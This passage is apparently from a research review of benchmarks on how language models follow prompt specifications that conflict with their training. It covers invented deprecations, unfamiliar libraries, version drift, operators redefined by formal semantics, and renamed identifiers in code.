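|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 5.1% / 94.9% | 1.9% / 83.3% | 5.3% / 94.7% |
| 3B | 15.6% / 84.4% | 9.4% / 75.8% | 8.1% / 91.9% |
| 8B | 17.4% / 82.6% | 25.7% / 52.2% | 10.6% / 89.4% |

The first figure in each pair is the share of programs that followed the announcement, and the second is the share that relied on the model's prior knowledge. When a function had been replaced, the remaining programs used both the old and new names or neither.

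Models followed memory over the prompt in every condition tested, though the larger models did so less often. Bae and colleagues write in their introduction and conclusion that larger models rely more on memory. That fits their question-answering results but not their code results, as they acknowledge when discussing the code results. They think the larger models relied less on memory there because they are better at giving the prompt priority. Greater skill may also matter, because a model that can't use a function needs to know another way to solve the exercise.

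Bae and colleagues also conclude that naming a replacement may do harm, because programs that followed the prompt were less often correct when it named one. For the 8B model, this decline appears only as a share of the programs that followed the prompt. As a share of all its output, programs that followed the prompt and passed the tests stayed at 14.1% whether or not the prompt named a replacement. Naming one produced more attempts to comply, but the additional attempts failed. For the smaller models, the share of all output that was both compliant and correct fell when the prompt named a replacement.

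These deprecations were invented, so a model had good reason to doubt them. It would be odd for Python's developers to add a function called `new_sorted`, and removing a common operator would break almost every program. Models followed the prompt least often on operators, which Bae and colleagues find unsurprising. Only the wording that asks the model to imagine a language avoids this problem. The published results combine all three wordings, so we can't tell whether models complied more often with that one than with those that present the change as real.

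Even so, adoption was about 93% in one study, while at most 26% of programs followed the prompt in the other. The studies used different models, and Ashik and colleagues supplied real documentation for plausible changes, but I would guess that much of the gap comes from the task.

When a model is asked to demonstrate `numpy.histogram`, using that function is the goal, but a model asked to solve an exercise without `sorted` has to follow the restriction while working on the exercise. Most rules in a design document are like the restriction on `sorted`.

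### Libraries the model has never seen

Companies often write their own libraries, which never appear in public training data. A model hasn't learned an older version of such a library, so testing it on one helps show how many of its errors come from conflict with prior knowledge and how many come from difficulty using unfamiliar documentation.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To See is Not to Master*, simulated this situation with two recent public libraries that the tested models were unlikely to know: ndonnx, which works with arrays of numbers, and numba-cuda, which runs Python code on graphics processors. They supplied the exact specification of every function a task required, so the models didn't depend on a search for the right documentation. With these specifications, the share of the 187 numba-cuda tasks solved on the first attempt rose from 8.13% to 13.10% for Llama 3.1 8B,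 from 35.88% to 44.22% for Llama 3.1 70B, and from 29.95% to 39.04% for DeepSeek-V3.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Execution*, ran the same kind of comparison with three other models.

| Model | ndonnx: without / with documentation | numba-cuda: without / with documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 12.19% / 44.79% | 26.10% / 27.43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.26% / 51.48% | 52.94% / 53.48% |
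| GLM-4-Plus | 34.91% / 56.21% | 52.41% / 56.68% |

Documentation helped a great deal with ndonnx, but no model reached 60%. It made little difference with numba-cuda, partly because the starter code in many of those tasks contained strong hints that a model could follow using general knowledge of graphics programming.

Some of the failures don't involve conflicting prior knowledge. In one task the model had to scale each row of a table to a given mean, but it used the row's sum as the mean. In another it combined arrays whose shapes didn't match. Li and colleagues sort such failures into misuse of a single function, faulty combinations of functions, and a wrong plan for the whole task.

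Other failures seem to come from knowledge of a better-known library. One model called `ndonnx.where` with a single argument, as NumPy's `where` allows, although the documentation in its prompt listed three. Another model called `len(x)` on an ndonnx array, which works for Python lists and NumPy arrays but raises an error in ndonnx. It also called `average`, which exists in NumPy but not in ndonnx. Prior knowledge can therefore interfere even with an unfamiliar library if it resembles a familiar one, so the private-library studies control for prior knowledge less well than they first appear to.

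Models seem to learn things from practice with a library that they don't learn from its documentation. Zhang and colleagues generated exercises for each library and trained models on them, which raised scores by 14 to 32 percentage points over the same models without documentation. Li and colleagues left the models unchanged but stored lessons from earlier runs and added them to later prompts, which raised scores by an average of 18 points.

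Earlier work on updates to known libraries suggested the same. *CodeUpdateArena* (2024) paired invented updates to real functions with tasks that require them. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026), which uses this benchmark, gives the example of a sort function that gains the argument `reverse=True`. In *CodeUpdateArena*'s experiments on three models, one of two simple alternatives greatly outperformed placing the update in the prompt. A follow-up, *ReCode* (2025), uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs during training, to make models attend more to updates in their prompts.

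### Naming a version without describing it

Developers often give a model only a library's version number, so the model has to rely on its training for how that version behaves. Misra and colleagues tested this with 328 Python problems from 26 libraries, all about documented changes in versions released between 2014 and 2023. Most models' training data included these versions, so the difficulty lay in applying the rules of the right one. The best models of mid-2025 solved about half of the problems.

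Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *LibEvoBench*, studied the same question with newer models and far more data, covering 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. GPT-5.4 averaged 92.0 on functions that had stayed the same across versions and 86.4 on functions that had changed. When models had to fill in a missing function call in real code, a description of the function with its name removed improved accuracy by 10 to 20 points, but adding the required version number brought no further gain. Because the description didn't include what had changed, the improvement doesn't show that models follow documented updates.

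The models rarely chose functions missing from the requested version. In uncertain cases, they defaulted to common functions that work in most versions. They were less reliable with parameters. When they had to write out a function's full parameter list, typically 6% to 14% of their answers belonged to a different version.

In *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions*, Rasyidi and Faiz (2026) asked 17 models to write programs for named versions of Qiskit, a quantum computing toolkit. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 72% of attempts for version 0.43, 43% for version 1.3 and 85% for version 2.0. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, succeeded in 25% of attempts for version 1.3, but 69% of the same programs worked in version 2.0. Rasyidi and Faiz infer that the model often wrote newer code regardless of the version in the prompt. The scores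 for version 1.3 are somewhat harsh because a program that ran correctly but triggered a deprecation warning did not count as a success.

The VersionExec benchmark in *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) applies the idea of a discriminating input to library versions. It runs each solution with both the old and the new version of a library and discards any that passes with both.

### Current models and agents with documentation

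*DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on documented changes. It collected 95 real projects that broke after an upgrade to a new major version of a library, and tested whether models could repair the code. A repair counted as a success if it passed the project's own tests for the broken parts. Some prompts gave only the library's name and the two version numbers, while others added the raw release notes or migration guide. In the paper's own method, the model first condensed those documents into short rules that matched each old name to its replacement. The final prompt gave the rules, the places in the code where they applied, and advice on the type of change.

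| System | Version numbers only | Raw release notes | Distilled rules and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, single call | 82.1% | 74.7% | 89.5% |
| Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 73.7% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6, single call | 71.6% | 61.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 81.1% | 57.9% | not tested |

Raw documentation lowered every system's score by 7 to 23 points. When the model was called only once, it returned no changes in 32 cases, up from 21. Yang and colleagues found that models often wrongly treated the code as already compatible with the new version.

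The raw documentation probably distracted the models more than it conflicted with their prior knowledge. The upgrades are well known, such as JUnit 4 to 5 and Vue 2 to 3, and the high scores without any documentation suggest that the models had already learned how to make them. The release notes agreed with that knowledge but buried the relevant lines among many others. The result therefore doesn't show that raw documentation would hurt when a model hasn't learned about the change and has little other information about it.

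With Claude Opus 4.6, removing either the advice on the type of change or the evidence from the documents lowered the success rate to 61.1%, below the 71.6% it achieved with no help. GPT-5.5 was less sensitive and stayed above its unaided score in both cases. Every system whose results Yang and colleagues broke down by type of change repaired all the projects in which functions had only moved, but only 55% to 70% of those in which the library's whole design had changed.

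Rasyidi and Faiz also used documentation to help models repair programs that worked in one Qiskit version and failed in a later one. They gave each model the failing program, the error message and notes on the changes. Repair success rates for the 16 models they compared directly ranged from 19% to 59%. Several models repaired every program that had to move to version 2.0, but several repaired almost none of those that had to move to version 1.3.

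Yang and colleagues did not let the agents run code while they worked. Agents normally can, and running code helps a great deal with outdated calls. When Misra and colleagues returned the error from a failed test to the model, success rates rose by roughly 10 to 20 points, and GPT-4.1-mini went from 44% to 68%. Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, give feedback even earlier by checking unfinished Rust programs while the model is still writing them, including programs that depend on recently updated libraries. In most of their tests with seven models, this left fewer errors than waiting to check the finished program.

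Such feedback depends on a visible error. Cipollone and colleagues point out that an agent looks up documentation only when it notices a gap in its knowledge, and a familiar call that still runs gives it no reason to look. They tested models without tools, so they did not measure how often this happens to agents that have them. But even with the new documentation in its prompt, an agent that writes the old call and sees it run gets no sign of a problem unless one of its tests checks the behaviour that changed.

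## What happens when familiar symbols are given new meanings?

A library upgrade changes some functions but not the rest of the programming language. Researchers can create a sharper conflict with a model's prior knowledge by redefining something that appears in almost every program, such as `print` or `+`. The new meaning, which exists only in the prompt, then competes with the one used throughout the model's training data.

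Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, did this with Python's built-in functions. Python allows programmers to reassign the names of these functions, so a single line can exchange two of them:

```python
len, print = print, len
def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `print` measures length and `len` prints, so the correct continuation is `len(print(x))`. The familiar `print(len(x))` would print `x` and then stop with an error, because the printing function returns `None`, which has no length.

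The researchers collected 1,000 functions from public code on GitHub, each with a short description and at least two built-in functions. Above each one, they added a line that swapped the names of two of those built-ins. They prepared two versions of the code after the description: the original, which the swap had made wrong, and one with the two names exchanged to match the swap. They checked which version each model gave the higher probability.

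Every model in this test, including versions of GPT-3, Codex and OPT, preferred the wrong version every time. Random guessing would have been right about half the time, so a score of zero suggests that the models consistently favoured the symbols' usual meanings. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models favoured the wrong version more strongly, though the trend was less regular in OPT than in the original GPT-3 models. Other families showed no clear trend. The larger of the two Codex models favoured the wrong version less strongly, but two sizes are too few to establish a pattern.

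Chat models did slightly better when given both versions and asked to pick the correct one. Two Claude models chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did so in fewer than 4%. In a few manual conversations, Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 hints over several turns, but neither produced the correct code.

The design may exaggerate the effect, because the wrong version was real code from GitHub, which a model may have seen in training, while the corrected version was almost certainly new. Some of the preference could come from memorization of a particular function rather than from a general tendency to use `len` and `print` in their usual senses.

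### Python that counts from one

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from one instead of zero. For the list `["a", "b", "c"]`, index 1 gives `"b"` in Python and `"a"` in ThonPy. Using a standard set of Python exercises, they asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 to work out what ThonPy programs would do and to write new ones.

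ThonPy was one of 11 tasks, each with a usual version and an altered one. Others included addition in unusual number bases and chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The models did consistently worse on the altered versions, though usually better than chance.

A model might fail such a task because it missed the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added a much simpler question that depended on the same change. For ThonPy, this meant looking up an item in a short list. Across the 11 tasks, GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the full versions, so it applied the new rule less reliably when the rule was part of a larger task. Bae and colleagues' models had the same trouble solving an exercise without `sorted`.

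Many programming languages, including R and MATLAB, count from one, so the models' training data almost certainly included one-based indexing, though far less often in code that looks like Python. The addition results also suggest that frequency matters. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between its performance in base 10 and in bases 9, 11 and 16, but did not close it.

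### A formal rule for `+`

An instruction in English leaves some doubt about what the model took it to mean. The formal rules that Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote for their C-like language, C\*, reduce that doubt. In the main version, called small-step semantics, 78 rules each describe a single step of a program's execution. This is the rule that completes an addition:

```text
        v3 = v1 + v2
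  ------------------------
  ⟨v1 + v2, σ, χ⟩  →  v3
```

The part below the line describes the step. When the program reaches `v1 + v2` and both sides are already numbers, it replaces the expression with the number v3. The part above the line gives the value of v3. σ stands for the current values of the variables and χ for the loops that are running, and addition changes neither. Two other rules reduce the left and right sides to numbers before this one applies.

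The two plus signs have different roles. The lower one is a symbol in the program, while the upper one is ordinary arithmetic. To make `+` subtract, the researchers only need to change the upper sign:

```text
        v3 = v1 − v2
  ------------------------
  ⟨v1 + v2, σ, χ⟩  →  v3
```

They also defined C\* in the K framework, a notation with larger steps. This definition needs only one rule for addition and 36 in all.

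In the swapped condition, `+` and `-` exchange meanings, as do `*` and `/`, `<` and `>`, `<=` and `>=`, `==` and `!=`, and the symbols for "and" and "or". Words such as `while` and `break` keep their usual meanings. In the other condition, unfamiliar letters replace both the operators and these words, but the operations don't change.

Here is a small program, without the lines that declare its variables:

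```c
a = 7;
b = 2;
c = (a + b);
if (c > 6) { c = (c * b); } else { };
```

| Code | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|
| `c = (a + b)` | 7 + 2 = 9 | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| `c > 6` | Is 9 greater than 6? Yes | Is 5 less than 6? Yes |
| `c = (c * b)` | 9 × 2 = 18 | 5 ÷ 2 = 2, ignoring the remainder |

The final value of `c` is 18 with the usual meanings and 2 with the swapped ones. A single misreading is enough to make the answer wrong. For example, a model that correctly subtracts but reads `>` in the usual way will skip the last operation and answer 5.

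With unfamiliar symbols, the program might look like this (these symbols stand in for the Caucasian-Albanian letters in the experiment):

```text
a § 7;
b § 2;
c § (a † b);
¤ (c ¶ 6) { c § (c ‡ b); } ¥ { };
```

The rules define `†` as addition, `¶` as "greater than" and `‡` as multiplication, so `c` is again 18, but the model has to look up every symbol.

The prompts told the models to use only the supplied rules and to assume they were correct, so the rules were correct by definition. Real programs also redefine operators. Many languages let programmers give `+` a new meaning for a new type of object, and Thimmaiah and colleagues show a short Python class in which `+` subtracts.

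### Results by model

In the main task, the models had to predict the final value of every variable, and one wrong value made the whole answer wrong. The table gives the share of correct answers on 162 programs that the researchers adapted by hand from coding exercises. Half of these programs had 19 lines or fewer. The models received the small-step rules and one solved example.

| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
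|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 79% | 99% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 63% | 95% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 7% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 3% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 89% | 2% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 58% | 2% | 29% |

QwQ 32B, an open reasoning model, shows the contrast most clearly. It ran most programs correctly when the rules introduced new symbols, but failed almost completely when they gave new meanings to symbols it already knew. New symbols require at least as much attention to the rules, because they also replace words such as `while`. The extra errors under swapped meanings therefore probably come from the model's knowledge of the old meanings.

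A count of how many wrong answers matched the usual meanings would strengthen the evidence. Thimmaiah and colleagues scored each answer only as right or wrong, so a model that answered 18 in the example above and one that answered 5 would both have been marked wrong.

The researchers ruled out some other explanations by checking, before the main experiment, whether models could read the notation. Each model had to pick the English description of a rule from five options, and also pick the rule that matched a description. Most models were nearly perfect, including on the swapped rules. The exceptions were Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o mini, which reached only about 80% to 90% when choosing small-step rules. Most models could therefore recognise what the rule for `+` meant, even if they later failed to apply it.

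A model may split each unfamiliar letter into several tokens, which makes the prompt longer. To check whether this mattered, the researchers replaced the letters with symbols that GPT-4o mini reads as single tokens. Its score changed little, from 8.4% to 7.0%.

Some models' accuracy depended heavily on how the rules were written. QwQ 32B answered 71% of the swapped programs correctly with the K rules, but only 7% with the small-step rules. o3-mini did better with the small-step rules, scoring 63% compared with 41% under K. Repeated runs varied by only a percentage point or two, so these gaps are not chance. A model's tendency to fall back on a familiar meaning seems to depend partly on how the specification presents the new one, but these results don't favour one notation over the other.

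### Long programs

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored nearly perfectly on short programs but not on long ones. The researchers also generated 165 programs automatically, with a median length of 794 lines and many nested loops and conditions.

| Model and rules | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, K | 69% | 26% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, small-step | 69% | 39% | 47% |
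| GPT-5 mini, K | 51% | 14% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, small-step | 55% | 17% | 23% |
| QwQ 32B, K | 16% | 0% | 3% |
| QwQ 32B, small-step | 15% | 0% | 1% |

These programs are hard even with the usual meanings, and a single wrong variable counts as failure. Under the K rules and swapped meanings, Gemini still got 53% of the variables right in an average program, down from 94% with the usual meanings. Both kinds of change reduced its accuracy, but the swap had the larger effect. A long program gives the model many more chances to revert to the usual meaning, and each error can affect everything that follows.

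Another task asked for a full record of the execution, listing every rule and intermediate value in order. Only four models produced any completely correct records, even on the short programs. Under the small-step rules, Gemini scored 32% with the usual meanings and 35% with the swapped ones. Since the swap didn't lower its score, its difficulty was with keeping such a long record.

### What step-by-step reasoning repaired

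The researchers also tested models that normally answer immediately, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. These are the results on the short programs with the small-step rules.

| Model | Usual meanings: direct / step by step | Swapped: direct / step by step | New symbols: direct / step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25% / 77% | 5% / 2% | 12% / 48% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% / 69% | 4% / 3% | 19% / 33% |
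| Qwen2.5 14B | 28% / 68% | 6% / 4% | 8% / 41% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24% / 65% | 6% / 3% | 8% / 27% |

Reasoning step by step helped a lot when symbols had their usual meanings or were new, but not at all when their meanings were swapped. A likely explanation is that written steps help a model keep track of values and look up unfamiliar symbols. But when a step contains `7 + 2`, the model still has to write the next number, and 9 is by far the most familiar continuation. Later steps then build on that error.

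Training a model to reason at length wasn't enough by itself either. The three DeepSeek models in the earlier table were trained this way and scored 2% or 3% on swapped meanings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and o3-mini did far better, but we can't tell from the experiment which part of their training made the difference.

### When new symbols hurt more than swapped ones

In a September 2026 follow-up, *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues appeared to find the opposite. They used the same language, rules and programs but gave models an easier task. A model had to decide whether a program would run successfully or stop with an error and, if it would stop, name the rule behind the error.

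The researchers made five broken versions of each of 491 working programs. The errors were division by zero, modulo (remainder) by zero, an undeclared variable, and a `break` or a `continue` outside any loop. The models were open and had 3 to 32 billion parameters. On the short, hand-adapted programs, the median drop was 19 percentage points with swapped meanings and 32 with new symbols.

The strongest models didn't all follow this pattern, as the results under the K rules show.

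| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B, direct | 90% | 75% | 32% |
| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99% | 79% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, direct | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, step by step | 99% | 81% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 99% | 77% | 98% |

Swapped meanings were again harder than new symbols for the DeepSeek model and for Ministral with step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised Ministral's score on new symbols from 32% to 91%, but its score on swapped meanings only from 75% to 79%. Similarly, in the earlier study, reasoning helped with unfamiliar symbols but not with redefined ones.

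The design of the task probably explains most of the remaining disagreement, although Marinov and colleagues did not test this explanation. Of the five errors, only division by zero uses an operator that the swap changes. The modulo sign, `break` and `continue` keep their meanings, and an undeclared variable is an error whatever `+` means. A model could therefore find most of the errors without accounting for the swap.

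Division by zero is different because the swap exchanges `/` and `*`. The faulty line `a = (3045 / 0)` becomes `a = (3045 * 0)`, which looks like a harmless multiplication. Marinov and colleagues found that models became worse at detecting this error under the swap, and they suspect the cause is a bias towards the usual meaning of division.

The size of the losses supports this reading. Division by zero accounts for one sixth of the programs, so a model that missed every such case and otherwise did as well as before would lose about 17 points. The three strongest models lost between 18 and 27 points. The remaining loss could come from programs in which a swapped comparison decides whether the faulty line runs, or from valid programs that multiply by zero, which the swap makes look like division by zero.

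New symbols, by contrast, affect four of the five errors. To find a misplaced `break`, a model has to learn which symbol means `break` and not confuse it with the one for `continue`. Marinov and colleagues found that new symbols made these two errors harder to find, more so than the others. Many of the models were also small or had to answer immediately, and such models also learned new symbols poorly in the earlier study.

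Both studies tested the DeepSeek model. Under the small-step rules and swapped meanings, it predicted the final values correctly for 3% of programs, but judged 71% correctly when it only had to find errors. Few of the error questions depend on the changed operators, while predicting final values usually does. The follow-up therefore gives little reason to doubt that old meanings interfere with redefined symbols. It also shows that unfamiliar symbols themselves make the task harder, especially for weaker models.

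### Predicting execution and writing code

Most of these experiments asked models to predict what a program would do, which is a different task from writing code. To predict the final values, a model must work out every intermediate result correctly. When it writes code, the computer does those calculations, and the model only has to choose the right symbol in each place. The model can also run the program and check the output. Gemini's 26% on long programs therefore does not estimate how often it would write correct code in a language with swapped operators.

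Writing code gives a model's habits another way to interfere, because the model has to produce the unusual symbol itself. If a specification swaps `+` and `-`, the model must write `a - b` to get a sum, though its training favours `a + b`. Wu and colleagues' ThonPy exercises are the closest test of this among the studies discussed here, and the models wrote worse programs in ThonPy than in Python. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also used code as the answer, but in their main test the models only ranked two finished versions.

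*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested code generation in five esoteric languages, which people invented mostly as puzzles or jokes. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Models had little prior knowledge of these languages that could conflict with the documentation. GitHub listed 2,028 projects under Brainfuck and 125 under Whitespace, compared with 684,596 under Python.

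The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than those in the other experiments. They received 80 programming problems and the full documentation for each language. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, even with five attempts and feedback from running the code. Adding three worked examples raised the average by less than a percentage point.

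A specification can therefore be hard to follow even when it doesn't conflict with what a model has learned. These languages are also awkward by design, and Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores to both that difficulty and the models' unfamiliarity with the languages. C\* with new symbols was much easier for strong models because only the symbols were new. Variables, loops and conditions still worked as they do in C, so the models could use what they knew about them.

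The comparison suggests that a new notation works better when it keeps familiar structure but gives new names to operations that behave differently. Strong models generally handled an unknown symbol for subtraction better than a `+` that subtracts. The newest models in the swapped-symbol tests date from 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro already made almost no errors with short programs. Later models can probably match that, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on the 794-line programs are a reason to test a redefined symbol throughout a long program, not only in the first few lines.

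## How does renaming familiar identifiers change what a model produces?

Redefinition keeps a familiar symbol but changes what it does. Consistent renaming instead gives each identifier one new name everywhere and leaves the program's behavior unchanged. The new names can still make a large difference to a model that reads or writes the code.

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, used four kinds of renaming. Here is a function that returns the lower median of a list, followed by a version for each kind:

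```python
# original names
def lower_median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    middle = (len(ordered) - 1) // 2
    return ordered[middle]

# neutral placeholders
def method1(var1):
    var2 = sorted(var1)
    var3 = (len(var2) - 1) // 2
    return var2[var3]

# visually confusing strings
def lIl1(l1Il):
    lI1l = sorted(l1Il)
    l11I = (len(lI1l) - 1) // 2
    return lI1l[l11I]

# terms from another field
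def adrenaline(glucagon):
    insulin = sorted(glucagon)
    cortisol = (len(insulin) - 1) // 2
    return insulin[cortisol]

# misleading names
def largest(values):
    descending = sorted(values)
    last = (len(descending) - 1) // 2
    return descending[last]
```

All five return 3 for [1, 3, 5, 9]. The names `sorted` and `len` stay the same because they belong to Python.

Neutral placeholders remove the meaning of a name but still show whether it belongs to a function or a variable. The confusing strings remove that distinction too and make the variables hard to tell apart. Medical terms keep the variables distinct but add meanings unrelated to the task. Misleading names suggest a particular wrong behaviour, so someone who skimmed the last version would expect it to return 9.

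Some researchers use synonyms instead, such as `central_value` for `lower_median`. A synonym keeps most of the meaning but is less likely to match code from the model's training data.

### Writing functions for renamed projects

In *Unseen Horizons* (2025), Zhang, Xie and colleagues tested whether models could still write code for real projects without the familiar names. Their benchmark, ObfusEval, has 1,354 C functions from five open-source projects, with about half from the database Redis.

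Each model received a description of a function, its declaration, and a list of data structures and other functions it might need, some of them irrelevant. The researchers inserted the model's code into the project, compiled it and ran the project's own tests. Each model had five attempts per function. The models were GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all from 2023 or 2024.

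The researchers disguised the functions at three levels. At the name level, they reworded the description and replaced every meaningful identifier in the code and its surroundings. For example, `addReplyBulkCString` became `appendResponseBulkCString`, which is closer to a synonym than to a placeholder. At the structure level, they copied the contents of the functions that the target function called into the target function itself. At the logic level, they rewrote the code by hand to do the same job in a different way. They used this last change only in completion tasks, where the model saw part of the function and wrote the rest.

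| Task and change | Functions | Passed before | Passed after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write: names | 1,354 | 21.1% | 15.8% | 25.1% |
| Write: structure | 450 | 18.4% | 12.5% | 32.1% |
| Write: names and structure | 450 | 18.4% | 6.9% | 62.5% |
| Complete: names | 1,354 | 20.0% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| Complete: logic | 159 | 19.6% | 16.6% | 15.3% |
| Complete: names and logic | 159 | 19.6% | 15.6% | 20.4% |

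The 62.5% fall is relative and amounts to 11.5 percentage points. It also isn't the effect of names alone, because copying in the contents of other functions can make the target longer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a longer target may be harder to write.

The table's averages give each project equal weight, which makes the effect of renaming alone look larger than it is. The Redis score barely changed when the researchers replaced only the names (14.3% to 13.9%), while scores for the two smallest projects, with 78 and 89 functions, fell by about half. If every function counts equally, the pass rate for writing whole functions falls from 19.3% to 16.9%, a relative drop of about 13%. Changing both names and structure still has a large effect when functions are weighted equally, with a drop from 14.7% to 6.5%.

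Much of the models' code didn't compile. About 31% of the compilation errors were calls to undeclared functions, and 20% were references to parts of a data structure that didn't exist. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models were drawing on similar functions and structures from their training data. They don't report how often the missing name was the one used before renaming. This would be useful to know, since a model that wrote `addReplyNull` in the renamed project would almost certainly have remembered Redis. A lower score after renaming doesn't by itself show that a model was remembering.

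### Names that point to a different program

A name can also determine what the model writes next. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, gave models a function's name and opening lines, without a description of the problem, and asked them to finish the function. The misleading names came from another program chosen at random. The table shows the share of completed functions that passed their tests.

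| Model | Original | Synonyms | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66.9% | 61.4% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 52.3% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 83.1% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.2% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

Placeholders did little harm, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 scored slightly higher with them. Misleading names did the most harm to every model. Scores were lower with synonyms than with placeholders in all four cases, which is surprising if meaningful names help models. Shen and colleagues suggest that a near-synonym may introduce new associations. If so, such associations could also explain some of the drop in scores in ObfusEval.

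One function in their test computes the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of a set of numbers from their mean. The model was given the first line, which calculates the mean. GPT-3.5 completed the function correctly with the original names and with placeholders. When the researchers renamed the function `even_odd_count` and the variable holding the mean `even_count`, the model's completion didn't use the calculated mean and instead returned the difference between the counts of even and odd numbers.

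Another version swapped the names `mean` and `mean_absolute_deviation`. The variable now called `mean_absolute_deviation` still held the ordinary mean, but the model immediately returned it as the answer.

These are single examples, but a larger test gave similar results. Models read a piece of code and chose between two descriptions, one of that code and one of the program that had supplied the misleading names. GPT-4o mini chose correctly 99% of the time with the original names and with placeholders, but only 76% of the time with misleading names. GPT-3.5 fell from 93% to 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

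Shen and colleagues warned models that the names in a piece of code might have been changed, and asked them to substitute placeholders before summarising it. This reduced the damage from misleading names but did not remove it. Names mattered much less when nearby code determined the answer. When models were asked for the type of a variable, such as a number or a list, their results changed by only about three percentage points if the variable had a neutral or misleading name.

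### Describing and running renamed code

Le and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on two tasks that should depend on names to very different degrees. The first was summarizing a program, which means explaining what it is for, and names often indicate that. The second was predicting a program's output, which requires only the operations in the code.

Hiding the names in whole classes (groups of related functions) from the ClassEval benchmark lowered the score for GPT-4o's summaries from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Llama 4 Maverick's score fell from 86.2 to 66.4, Qwen3-Coder's from 87.2 to 72.1, and DeepSeek V3's from 87.7 to 76.7. For a class that implements Minesweeper, GPT-4o identified the game and explained how to win it when the original names were present, but when they were hidden it described updates to a grid line by line and never identified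 the game.

GPT-4o graded the summaries, including its own, so the exact scores deserve some caution. Renaming had less effect on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, where GPT-4o fell only from 73.4 to 70.1 and Llama 4 Maverick rose slightly. Contest programmers tend to use names like `a` and `n`, so renaming removed less information, and the algorithm itself usually shows what the program is for.

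Models' accuracy in predicting program outputs also depended on names. These are the shares of correct predictions for 96 of the more complex LiveCodeBench programs, averaged over five runs.

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Confusing strings | Another field | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 75.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 89.7% | 93.8% |
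| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3% | 98.6% | 91.8% | 98.6% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2% | 65.3% | 56.4% | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Confusing strings did the most damage to all four models, while misleading names did fairly little. We would expect the reverse if the models were mainly guessing from the meaning of names. I suspect much of the loss comes from mixing up variables. A model tracking `lI1l` and `l11I` over many steps can easily copy the wrong one, whereas `largest` and `last` are easy to keep apart even when they are misleading.

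Le and colleagues also tested more directly for remembered answers. They gave the programs discriminating inputs, which are new values that change the correct output, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. They left out programs with few possible outputs, such as true or false, because a match could easily be chance.

On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output in 13 cases with the original names, 5 with confusing strings and 2 with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick the counts were 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output. The counts are small, but they are better evidence of recall than a drop in accuracy would be, because a model that had merely lost track of the variables would be unlikely to produce the old answer. The original names seem to have helped GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick recall it.

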